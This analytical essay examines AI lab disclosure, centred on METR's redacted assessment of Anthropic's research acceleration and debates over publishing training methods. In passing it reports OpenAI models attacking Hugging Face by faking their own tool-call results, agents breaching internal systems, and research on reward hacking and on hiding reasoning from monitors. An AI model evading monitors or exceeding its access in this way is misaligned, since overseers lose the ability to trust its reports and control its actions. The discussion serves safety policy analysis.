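The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and internal AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

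*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented". The access covered measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the scores of unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR learned when each model had become available to most employees, which let it put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. But METR worked only from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

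Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Partway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. This was a loss, because compute figures would have been some of the most direct evidence of whether Anthropic uses its lead for safety work.

Under the terms for publication, METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. In return, METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

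### The estimate

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a gradable result) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. After October 2025, the company's score rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

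The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of them fit the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement.

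Including the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with one of its smaller models. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looked only at the public models could argue that the pace had stayed the same apart from a single jump with the Mythos model. Adding the internal models makes that argument hard to maintain.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, though this figure is much less certain than the overall estimate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said that AI had made it worth trying ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to code. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

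### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the private evidence consisted of key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more compute), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

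The table below lists these categories alongside related conclusions that METR was able to publish. The last column is a guess, since only Anthropic and METR have seen the redacted passages.

| Evidence withheld | Related conclusion that METR published | What a rival might learn from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Key intermediate measures | Models are improving about twice as fast as before | Which early signs predict a better model |
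| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | How much better methods are worth, and so how much to spend looking for them |
| Details of bottlenecks | Nothing obvious would stop further acceleration over the next year | Which obstacles Anthropic has already got past |
| Details of forecasts | Staff see "signs of life" that AI could soon contribute to training on its own | What Anthropic expects its next model to achieve |

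These categories are closest to the lowest degree of disclosure, which reveals that a method works and how well, but not how to carry it out. Even this can be valuable. If a redacted passage showed that one change to reinforcement learning had produced half of a year's gains, a rival would know where to send its best researchers. Some passages may have been more specific, because METR found certain redactions hard to describe without revealing the protected information.

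Some of the published evidence was weaker than the evidence withheld. For example, the public can see the results of informal emoji polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered these polls very loose evidence, and the measures it relied on most were withheld.

Redactions don't always remove this much important information. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that work inside AI companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where marked in the text. The speed of research is harder to discuss in public because the reasons for it are trade secrets, so separating what critics needed from what rivals wanted was harder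 than it was with Astra's depth.

### Two versions of the August risk report

Alongside the assessment, METR reviewed part of a report Anthropic had published in August on the risks of its models. Anthropic had also given METR a private version. Brinsa compares the two versions' statements on whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research.

The public version said that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it said was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

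The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out Anthropic's doubts, and a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further. After she read the November assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, it seemed to her that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

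This was the second time in 2026 that METR had criticized how Anthropic argued this point. In a review of the February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but called the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version after this review.

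No outsider could have found the discrepancy in the August report without seeing both versions. Anthropic also let METR publish it, including sentences that made the company look less than candid, so the redactions were evidently not just a way to hide embarrassing facts.

### What private access achieved

A company has reasons to exaggerate how much AI is speeding up its research, to impress investors, and reasons to play it down, to avoid alarming regulators. METR had access to the underlying data and took no payment from Anthropic, so its estimate is much more credible than the company's own statement would have been. Mowshowitz reports that many people came to expect faster progress after reading METR's estimate. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

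The arrangement was less useful for finding out whether METR was right. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Evidence this ambiguous needs more readers. When Anthropic tested how often R1 acknowledged hints, another researcher could repeat the test and get a very different answer. Nobody can do the same with the redacted parts of METR's evidence, and METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

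Relying on a small team also makes each member's independence matter more. One of METR's evaluators had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. These are sensible precautions, but outsiders would rely on them less if they could see the evidence.

Outside researchers cannot build on the private data either. They learn from the assessment that Anthropic's methods have improved, but they get no new method to try on a small model. METR's findings also concern the speed of progress, not its effect on the models' behaviour. Records and interviews could not show whether a new kind of training had made Claude's reasoning harder to monitor or made Claude more likely to cheat. Finding that out would take experiments on the models and, as AISI found with reward hacking, knowledge of how Anthropic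 trains them.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. One source with experience of such dealings said that arguments were likely because the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to explain a risk.

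Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic wrote that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators would see this material instead, and share evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the right to require certain redactions.

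Amodei's promise and this right are compatible if "findings" means only conclusions. Anthropic did not rewrite METR's conclusions in November. However, an evaluator that can publish its conclusions but not the reasons for them cannot persuade anyone who doubts them, so the promise offered less than it seemed to.

The usual reply is that companies would give evaluators less access if they could not control what was published, which is plausible while access is voluntary. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions, but accepted them if that was "what it takes to get the report". METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so evaluators may have a reason to withhold criticism as well as confidential information.

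The reply is much weaker if the law requires access. Reuters cited experts who feared that the companies could dictate how others examine them unless there are agreed standards and legislation. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought Congress should see the full assessment. Even if access is voluntary, the reply justifies giving a company some control but doesn't justify any particular redaction. An evaluator could still ask for an independent person to settle disputed redactions.

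### Sharing secrets with more people

Proposals made in 2026 would let companies share sensitive information in tiers. Depending on how much harm a leak would do, the information could go to auditors, government bodies, vetted researchers or a trusted intermediary, though each tier carries its own risk.

Evaluators who work inside a company know the most, but there are few of them. METR, for instance, limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. AI companies want to hire the people best qualified to evaluate models, and Reuters reported that the companies worried evaluators would take what they had learned to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone evaluating one laboratory from working inside another at the same time. Such a ban would make leaks less likely, but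 could also make it harder to compare companies, as METR did in its pilot with four of them.

A legislature has more right to the information than a private evaluator, but less practice at assessing it. On 27 November the chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying that the material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

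The chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument is good. The fear of helping other developers is a reason not to publish the evidence, but it applies to a closed committee only if the committee leaks. Politicians and their staff might leak the evidence, by accident or because a striking fact is useful to them, and a copy on a parliamentary computer would give foreign spies another place to look. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting members read the document under supervision without keeping a copy. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to the concern that frontier companies put competition with their peers ahead of public safety. Outsiders cannot tell from the refusal whether safety or commerce mattered more, and the same is true of Anthropic's older publication policy.

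Vetted researchers would bring the most expertise, and could run the follow-up experiments that METR's assessment did not allow. There would also be many more of them, which makes a leak more likely. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, which is Conjecture's most hopeful assumption, six people will all keep it 94% of the time, but a hundred only 37% of the time. Not every leak would reach a capable rival, but researchers build their careers on publishing, and some will later join a competitor. A company could share different parts with different groups so that no single leak revealed everything, although each group would then understand less.

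An intermediary would check a company's evidence and pass on only the results. Fewer people would see the secrets, and the same experts could apply the same standard to several companies. The public would have to trust the intermediary much as it now has to trust METR, and a body that held the training secrets of every leading developer would be a more attractive target for thieves than any single developer.

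## The questions on which the two sides divide

MIRI, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic each disclosed a different amount. The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Case | What the developer disclosed | How soon others had the method | How soon outside safety work appeared | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research programme, 2018 | Its aim and a few themes | Never, as far as outsiders know | None on the withheld ideas | Nobody, as far as outsiders can tell |
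| OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | That RL on reasoning worked, and improved with more compute | 130 days for DeepSeek and Moonshot to match its published mathematics score | Four months, on other companies' models | OpenAI, which led DeepSeek by about a year and a half from its first results |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | The weights and much of the recipe; missing settings eight months later | Five days for a small copy; two months for recipes fuller than DeepSeek's | Three months on the model's reasoning; nine or more on its training | Outside researchers, small teams and anyone who wanted a free reasoning model |
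| OpenAI's Astra, September 2026 | A rough limit on depth, after a leak named the technique | The idea was public from 2023; OpenAI's version is still secret | Days for tests of the model; a month for experiments on other looped models | OpenAI, mainly |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Conclusions to the public; most of the best evidence only to METR | Not yet, as far as outsiders know | At once, but only METR's own | Anthropic, and people who forecast AI progress |

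In each of these cases, the first company to develop a new paradigm did not publish it straight away. DeepSeek published its method only after it had caught up with OpenAI, so R1 is evidence about publishing a method that was already spreading. It may understate both the benefit and the harm of a leader publishing first. The Astra and METR cases are no more than about three months old, so rivals may still copy what OpenAI and Anthropic withheld.

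Two people could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about publication, because they answered one of six further questions differently.

### Would the method have spread anyway?

The case against publishing a new training method depends on trailing developers getting it much sooner than they otherwise would. If publication makes little difference to when they get it, safety researchers benefit and those developers gain almost nothing.

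DeepSeek and Moonshot matched o1 quickly, which is good evidence that a method can spread without a paper. One reason is that staff change jobs. The paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may protect specific information but don't stop employees from taking general expertise with them. It cites a survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. Still, publication spreads a method more widely than a job change does, because it reaches every company on the same day.

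The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a model that separates what a follower learns from the leader from what it works out for itself. Gan wanted to know how long a country that paused AI development would stay ahead of a rival that did not. The follower's speed has two parts:

$$\text{speed} = a + \delta G$$

Here *a* is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, *G* is the gap between it and the leader, and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and diffusion slows. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after *T* months:

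$$T = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

*G*<sub>0</sub> is the gap when the leader halts, and *u* is the ratio, at that moment, of the follower's gains from diffusion to its gains from its own research.

Suppose the leader advances one unit a month and the follower has kept pace six months behind, so the gap is six units. Suppose also that the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Then the follower must get about 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, so diffusion supplies 80% of its progress. Through diffusion it closes 0.8 / 6, or about 13%, of the gap each month, *u* is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the formula gives a catch-up time of ln 5 / 0.133, or about 12 months. The follower makes up more than four of the six units in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

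The next table shows what happens to this follower if something slows diffusion. The last column uses another of Gan's results, that the gap behind a leader moving at a steady speed settles at (leader's speed − *a*)/*δ*.

| Diffusion | Months to catch a leader that halts | Eventual lag behind a leader that keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 | 6 months |
| Cut by a quarter | About 14 | 8 months |
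| Halved | About 16 | 12 months |
| Ended | About 30 | Grows without limit |

A leader that halts would gain about four extra months if diffusion were halved, and about 18 if it ended. A leader that keeps going would eventually gain more, though slowly. After a year of halved diffusion, the follower would be a little over nine months behind.

Both inputs are assumptions that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, which proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12. Gan's estimate that diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress assumes a six-month lead. A four-month lead would raise that share to 94%, and an eight-month lead would lower it to 58%. Ending diffusion would then stretch the catch-up time to about 67 months in the first case and about 19 in the second, so a small change in the assumed lead greatly changes the estimated value of secrecy. In Gan's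 fuller model, where research speeds up as models improve and compute grows, halving diffusion gives a catch-up time of 14.9 months, slightly less than in the simple version.

Diffusion in this model also covers every route by which knowledge reaches the follower, including publication, hiring, leaks and distillation. Nobody has measured publication's share. If it were a quarter, a leader that stopped all publication would gain about two months on a follower when it halted. The share could be smaller for companies that already publish little about their training, since followers have stayed within months of them. It could be much larger for a new paradigm that nobody outside the company had thought of.

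Openness may also change how fast the whole field advances. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied how often people set new records in nine areas, from superconductors to Formula 1. They tested the effect of openness with 19 programming contests on NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a quick way to find the best answer, so contestants compete to get closer to it. The earlier contests let everyone see the best solutions throughout, while later ones hid solutions for the first two days. Over periods of the same length, the open phases had about 2.3 times as many record-setting entries as the closed ones. Yin and Wang argue that people who can see the best solution can improve it piece by piece, while everyone else has to improve a worse one or try something completely new.

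Both sides can cite Yin and Wang's findings on data-science contests. Supporters of disclosure can say that outsiders who see the best methods will also find faults and remedies faster. Opponents can answer that a new record in these contests is a gain in capability, which is what they are afraid of speeding up. People divide in the same way over the finding that, in closed contests, the record holder kept breaking the record at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chances fell steeply as entries accumulated. That suggests secrecy can protect a lead. Whether that is good depends on how careful the leader is.

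The contests are a limited guide to AI. Yin and Wang counted records without considering the size of each improvement, and the organisers did not assign openness at random. Trying an idea in a programming contest also takes little compute, whereas trying a new training method can take thousands of chips.

### Is the follower short of methods or of compute?

If labs behind the leaders mainly lack chips, they can't make full use of a published training method, and publishing it does little harm. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that Chinese developers have excellent researchers but too little compute. It cites an analysis estimating that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's. It calls better algorithms a multiplier of compute and "not a substitute for it", and adds that finding them also takes compute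 for experiments.

A multiplier can still be worth a lot. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter export controls, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Suppose a leading American lab also had a secret method that tripled what each chip could achieve. A Chinese follower would then be at an effective disadvantage of 33 to 1, and publishing the method would bring that back to 11 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, the usual one for compute, publication would remove about a third of the disadvantage. The factor of three is made up, but a new paradigm could easily be worth more on the tasks it suits.

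Who benefits also depends on the method. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites evidence that much of the progress in algorithms is worth more to developers with more compute. Publishing such a method would help rivals with the most compute most, and could leave those with little relatively further behind.

The cases are mixed. Small teams that copied R1's recipe stayed well below R1, which is consistent with Anthropic's argument. But DeepSeek seems to have needed far less compute for R1 than OpenAI had for o1, so the compute a method requires can fall sharply within months. Investment figures also suggest that higher spending produces a smaller lead than one might expect. TNW (2026) reports that private investment in AI last year was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, and that the two countries' best models were only 2.7% apart. Private investment is a poor measure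 of compute, though, and a small difference in an overall score can hide a large one on hard tasks.

R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index (Business Today, 2026), but open models then fell behind again. TNW reports that by April 2026 the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024. One reading is that learning a method lets followers catch up for a while, but those with more compute then pull ahead. However, open models' lag in months hardly changed.

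Anthropic's behaviour does not fit perfectly with its argument. The company says that a shortage of compute holds Chinese developers back, yet six months later it removed evidence from METR's assessment because the evidence could accelerate other developers. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic was thinking mostly of rivals with plenty of chips, such as OpenAI and Google, since keeping a method secret matters most when competitors have enough compute to use it. But people who warn about careless or hostile followers do not usually mean those two companies, and both took part in METR's pilot study of risks from AI agents.

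### Do outside findings change what developers do?

The case for disclosure depends on outsiders finding something useful, developers hearing about it in time, and at least some developers changing course. The evidence is weaker for each successive step. Outsiders learned a good deal from R1, but inoculation prompting is the only outside technique that clearly resembles something a leading laboratory adopted. It did not depend on a published recipe, and Anthropic may have developed it independently.

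The Astra affair is a less encouraging example, since OpenAI reportedly adopted looping despite Korbak and colleagues' warning, which its own chief scientist had co-written. The warning may still have led OpenAI to use less looping, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique. Outsiders can't tell whether the limit put the company at a disadvantage.

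The time outside studies take may become a bigger problem. If METR is right about how fast Anthropic's models are improving, a nine-month study, like the quickest of those on R1's training, now comes out after as much progress as used to take 18 months. AI may speed up outside researchers too, but they will have weaker models to help them if companies keep their best ones internal.

Laboratories that follow the leaders may also benefit from papers that explain a method's faults, since they are likely to copy those faults along with the method. Khalifa and colleagues' finding that a few cheating examples can teach a model to cheat is useful to anyone who filters training data as DeepSeek did. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In one scenario, the leader slows its capability research and puts 25% of its compute into safety, and both countries eventually develop AI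 that surpasses the best human scientists. The chance of catastrophe is 90% if the follower relies on its own safety research, and 35% if it also adopts half of what the leader learns. These percentages come from assumed risks and are not forecasts, but they illustrate why someone worried about followers might want safety findings to spread as widely as possible.

Opponents of publishing training methods can accept all of this, because a company can publish a safety finding and withhold the method behind it. Supporters have to show that outside researchers would produce worse findings without the method. The best evidence for this is the difficulty Golechha and colleagues had in reproducing Anthropic's work on reward hacking.

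### Would weights or private access do as well?

Five of the nine outside studies of reasoning models compared earlier needed only open weights or readable reasoning. Someone who cares mostly about what models do, and less about why training made them that way, could reasonably ask for the weights and not mind if the training method went unpublished.

However, releasing a model's weights is riskier in one respect than publishing its training method. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, a method is most useful to developers that can afford to train a model, while weights are useful to criminals who can't. People who fear competition between laboratories should therefore worry more about the method. For those who fear fraud and hacking, the weights are the greater concern, so releasing them to satisfy safety researchers would be an odd compromise.

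Private access avoids both problems, but it makes research harder. The Planned Obsolescence blogger who ran METR's pilot study of four companies in early 2026 described the difficulties. METR had to decide in advance what argument it wanted to make about risk and then justify each question by its connection to misalignment. It could not simply ask a company to describe its training process. The answers went through lawyers and communications staff. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared, and when a wider group saw it, they raised many points that the small group had missed. One evaluator who worked inside a company had to hide from his own manager for three weeks how the exercise was going.

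METR asked the four companies whether they used architectures that let a model think in neuralese, and all four said no. Six months later, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used recurrent depth. OpenAI's answer may well have been true at the time, because Astra may not have been among the models in question, and a model that loops only a few times may not count as thinking in neuralese. But an evaluator can't spot a borderline case from a yes-or-no answer, whereas a description of the architecture would have prompted a follow-up question.

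Some recent proposals are meant to give evaluators more information without revealing training methods to competitors. Redwood Research wants companies to give outside experts the full results of their monitorability tests. The experts would run their own experiments and report to the public, with trade secrets removed. They would do this about every six months, for every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure, which distinguish sharing the evidence for a safety claim from sharing how to build a capable model. Its requirements would be light for early research and strictest for claims that affect whether a company releases a model or how a government regulates it.

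These proposals would work well for questions that evaluators already know to ask, but less well for surprises. That is the main reason Planned Obsolescence would prefer "total research transparency", under which everyone could see anything that an AI researcher at a leading company can see, apart from weights, customer data and a few other things. Planned Obsolescence admits that this would destroy the value of the companies' intellectual property and give up much of America's lead over China, and expects that the world will have to settle for outside audits. The plan is also part of a proposed agreement between the United States and China to regulate AI development together, so it gives much weaker support for one company publishing its methods alone, while its rivals keep theirs secret and nobody has agreed to slow down.

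### Is the greater danger at the frontier or behind it?

People who expect the first disaster to come from a leading company's own model will want as many people as possible to examine how the company made it, while those who expect it to come from a careless or hostile follower will want to keep the method away from followers, even if fewer people check the leader's work.

There is recent evidence of danger from frontier models. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of concerns about hacking. The article also listed a breach of internal systems by OpenAI's agents among the surprises of recent testing. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the article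 appeared.

Followers appear to have weaker ordinary safeguards. Anthropic's policy paper cites CAISI's finding that a May 2025 update of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. It also reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wants tighter limits on those companies, so it has a reason to choose unflattering figures, but the CAISI result comes from a government test. Anthropic also says the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Most of these harms require only the finished model. A follower that learned a better training method would make a more capable model with the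 same weak safeguards.

In Gan's model, the main source of danger depends on what the leader does. When both countries race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%, with 67 points coming from the leader's AI and 13 from the follower's. If the leader puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety, the total falls to 41%, with 11 points from the leader and about 31 from the follower. These figures depend on an assumed 75% risk for the leader at full speed, and on the assumption that the danger ends for both countries once one of them reaches the finish. Still, it seems right that the more careful the leader becomes, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from followers, so the case for secrecy is stronger for a cautious company than for a reckless one.

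The model also estimates the value of using a lead for safety research. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do this research, the chance of catastrophe is 29%. Halving diffusion lowers it to 25% with the same pause, and to 18% if the leader uses the extra time to extend the pause to about 15 months. Most of the benefit of secrecy in this scenario comes from the longer pause, so a company that keeps its method secret and then races ahead would get little of it.

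A leader can also use its head start to help defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the project, notes that the partners had found far more flaws than they had disclosed, so repairs may now be the slow part. Once attackers have comparable models, defenders' success will depend on how the two sides' abilities compare. Publishing Mythos's training method in April would probably have shortened the defenders' head start, and safety researchers seem unlikely to have found anything in a few months that would have made up for it.

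Glasswing's partners were mostly large American firms, and its terms excluded Chinese and Russian ones. The study leaves open whether excluded countries will respond by building defensive models of their own. If they do, a policy meant to slow the spread of hacking ability will have given more governments a reason to develop it.

### Does the method itself make models harder to oversee?

RL on reasoning, at least in its basic form, made models easier to oversee, so publishing a method like that spreads a relatively safe way of building capable models. Deep looping may make models harder to oversee, and a recipe that made it easy would encourage other developers to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. So someone could consistently favour publishing R1's recipe and oppose publishing Astra's.

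But a company that keeps such a method secret also hides the danger from the people most likely to object. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to prefer architectures that need written reasoning has little force if outsiders cannot tell whether a company follows it.

A partial solution is to work out some of the danger from the design alone. In *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, Redwood Research points out that its measure of how far a model can reason without writing anything down can be calculated before training starts. When Redwood Research applied the measure to open models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had much more depth per layer than most transformers, which the researchers found somewhat concerning. DeepSeek V4 Pro did too, but they traced its result to a flaw in their definition, which counted long chains of very small calculations. They could find both the warning sign and the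 mistake only because the companies had published the designs, and nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for Astra.

Because depth doesn't reflect the effects of training, companies would also have to test whether they can make a model hide its thinking. Redwood Research suggests giving a model a harmful side task while a monitor reads its reasoning. The model would first get a simple instruction not to get caught, then a carefully improved prompt, and finally training to avoid the monitor. A company could publish the results of such tests for a new method without publishing the method.

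People also disagree about how much hidden reasoning is dangerous. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that its author used to think a model would have to plan a whole escape in its head. The Hugging Face attack changed the author's mind, because the models faked the results of their own tool calls. A model that could do this unnoticed would gain time to think where nobody was watching, so it would need to hide only enough reasoning to set up the trick. The author guesses that twice GPT-4's depth is not enough for this, but that ten or twenty times might be. If so, the most dangerous thing to publish about looped models would be a reliable way to train them with many more loops, and a leading company that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret.

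A company that developed a training method that weakens oversight would have a commercial reason to use it. By Bostrom's argument about incentives, a company that had to share such a method would profit less from it and might not develop it. But sharing it would let rivals use it at once. No case so far shows which effect is stronger, because no leading company has published a method that it knew would weaken oversight.
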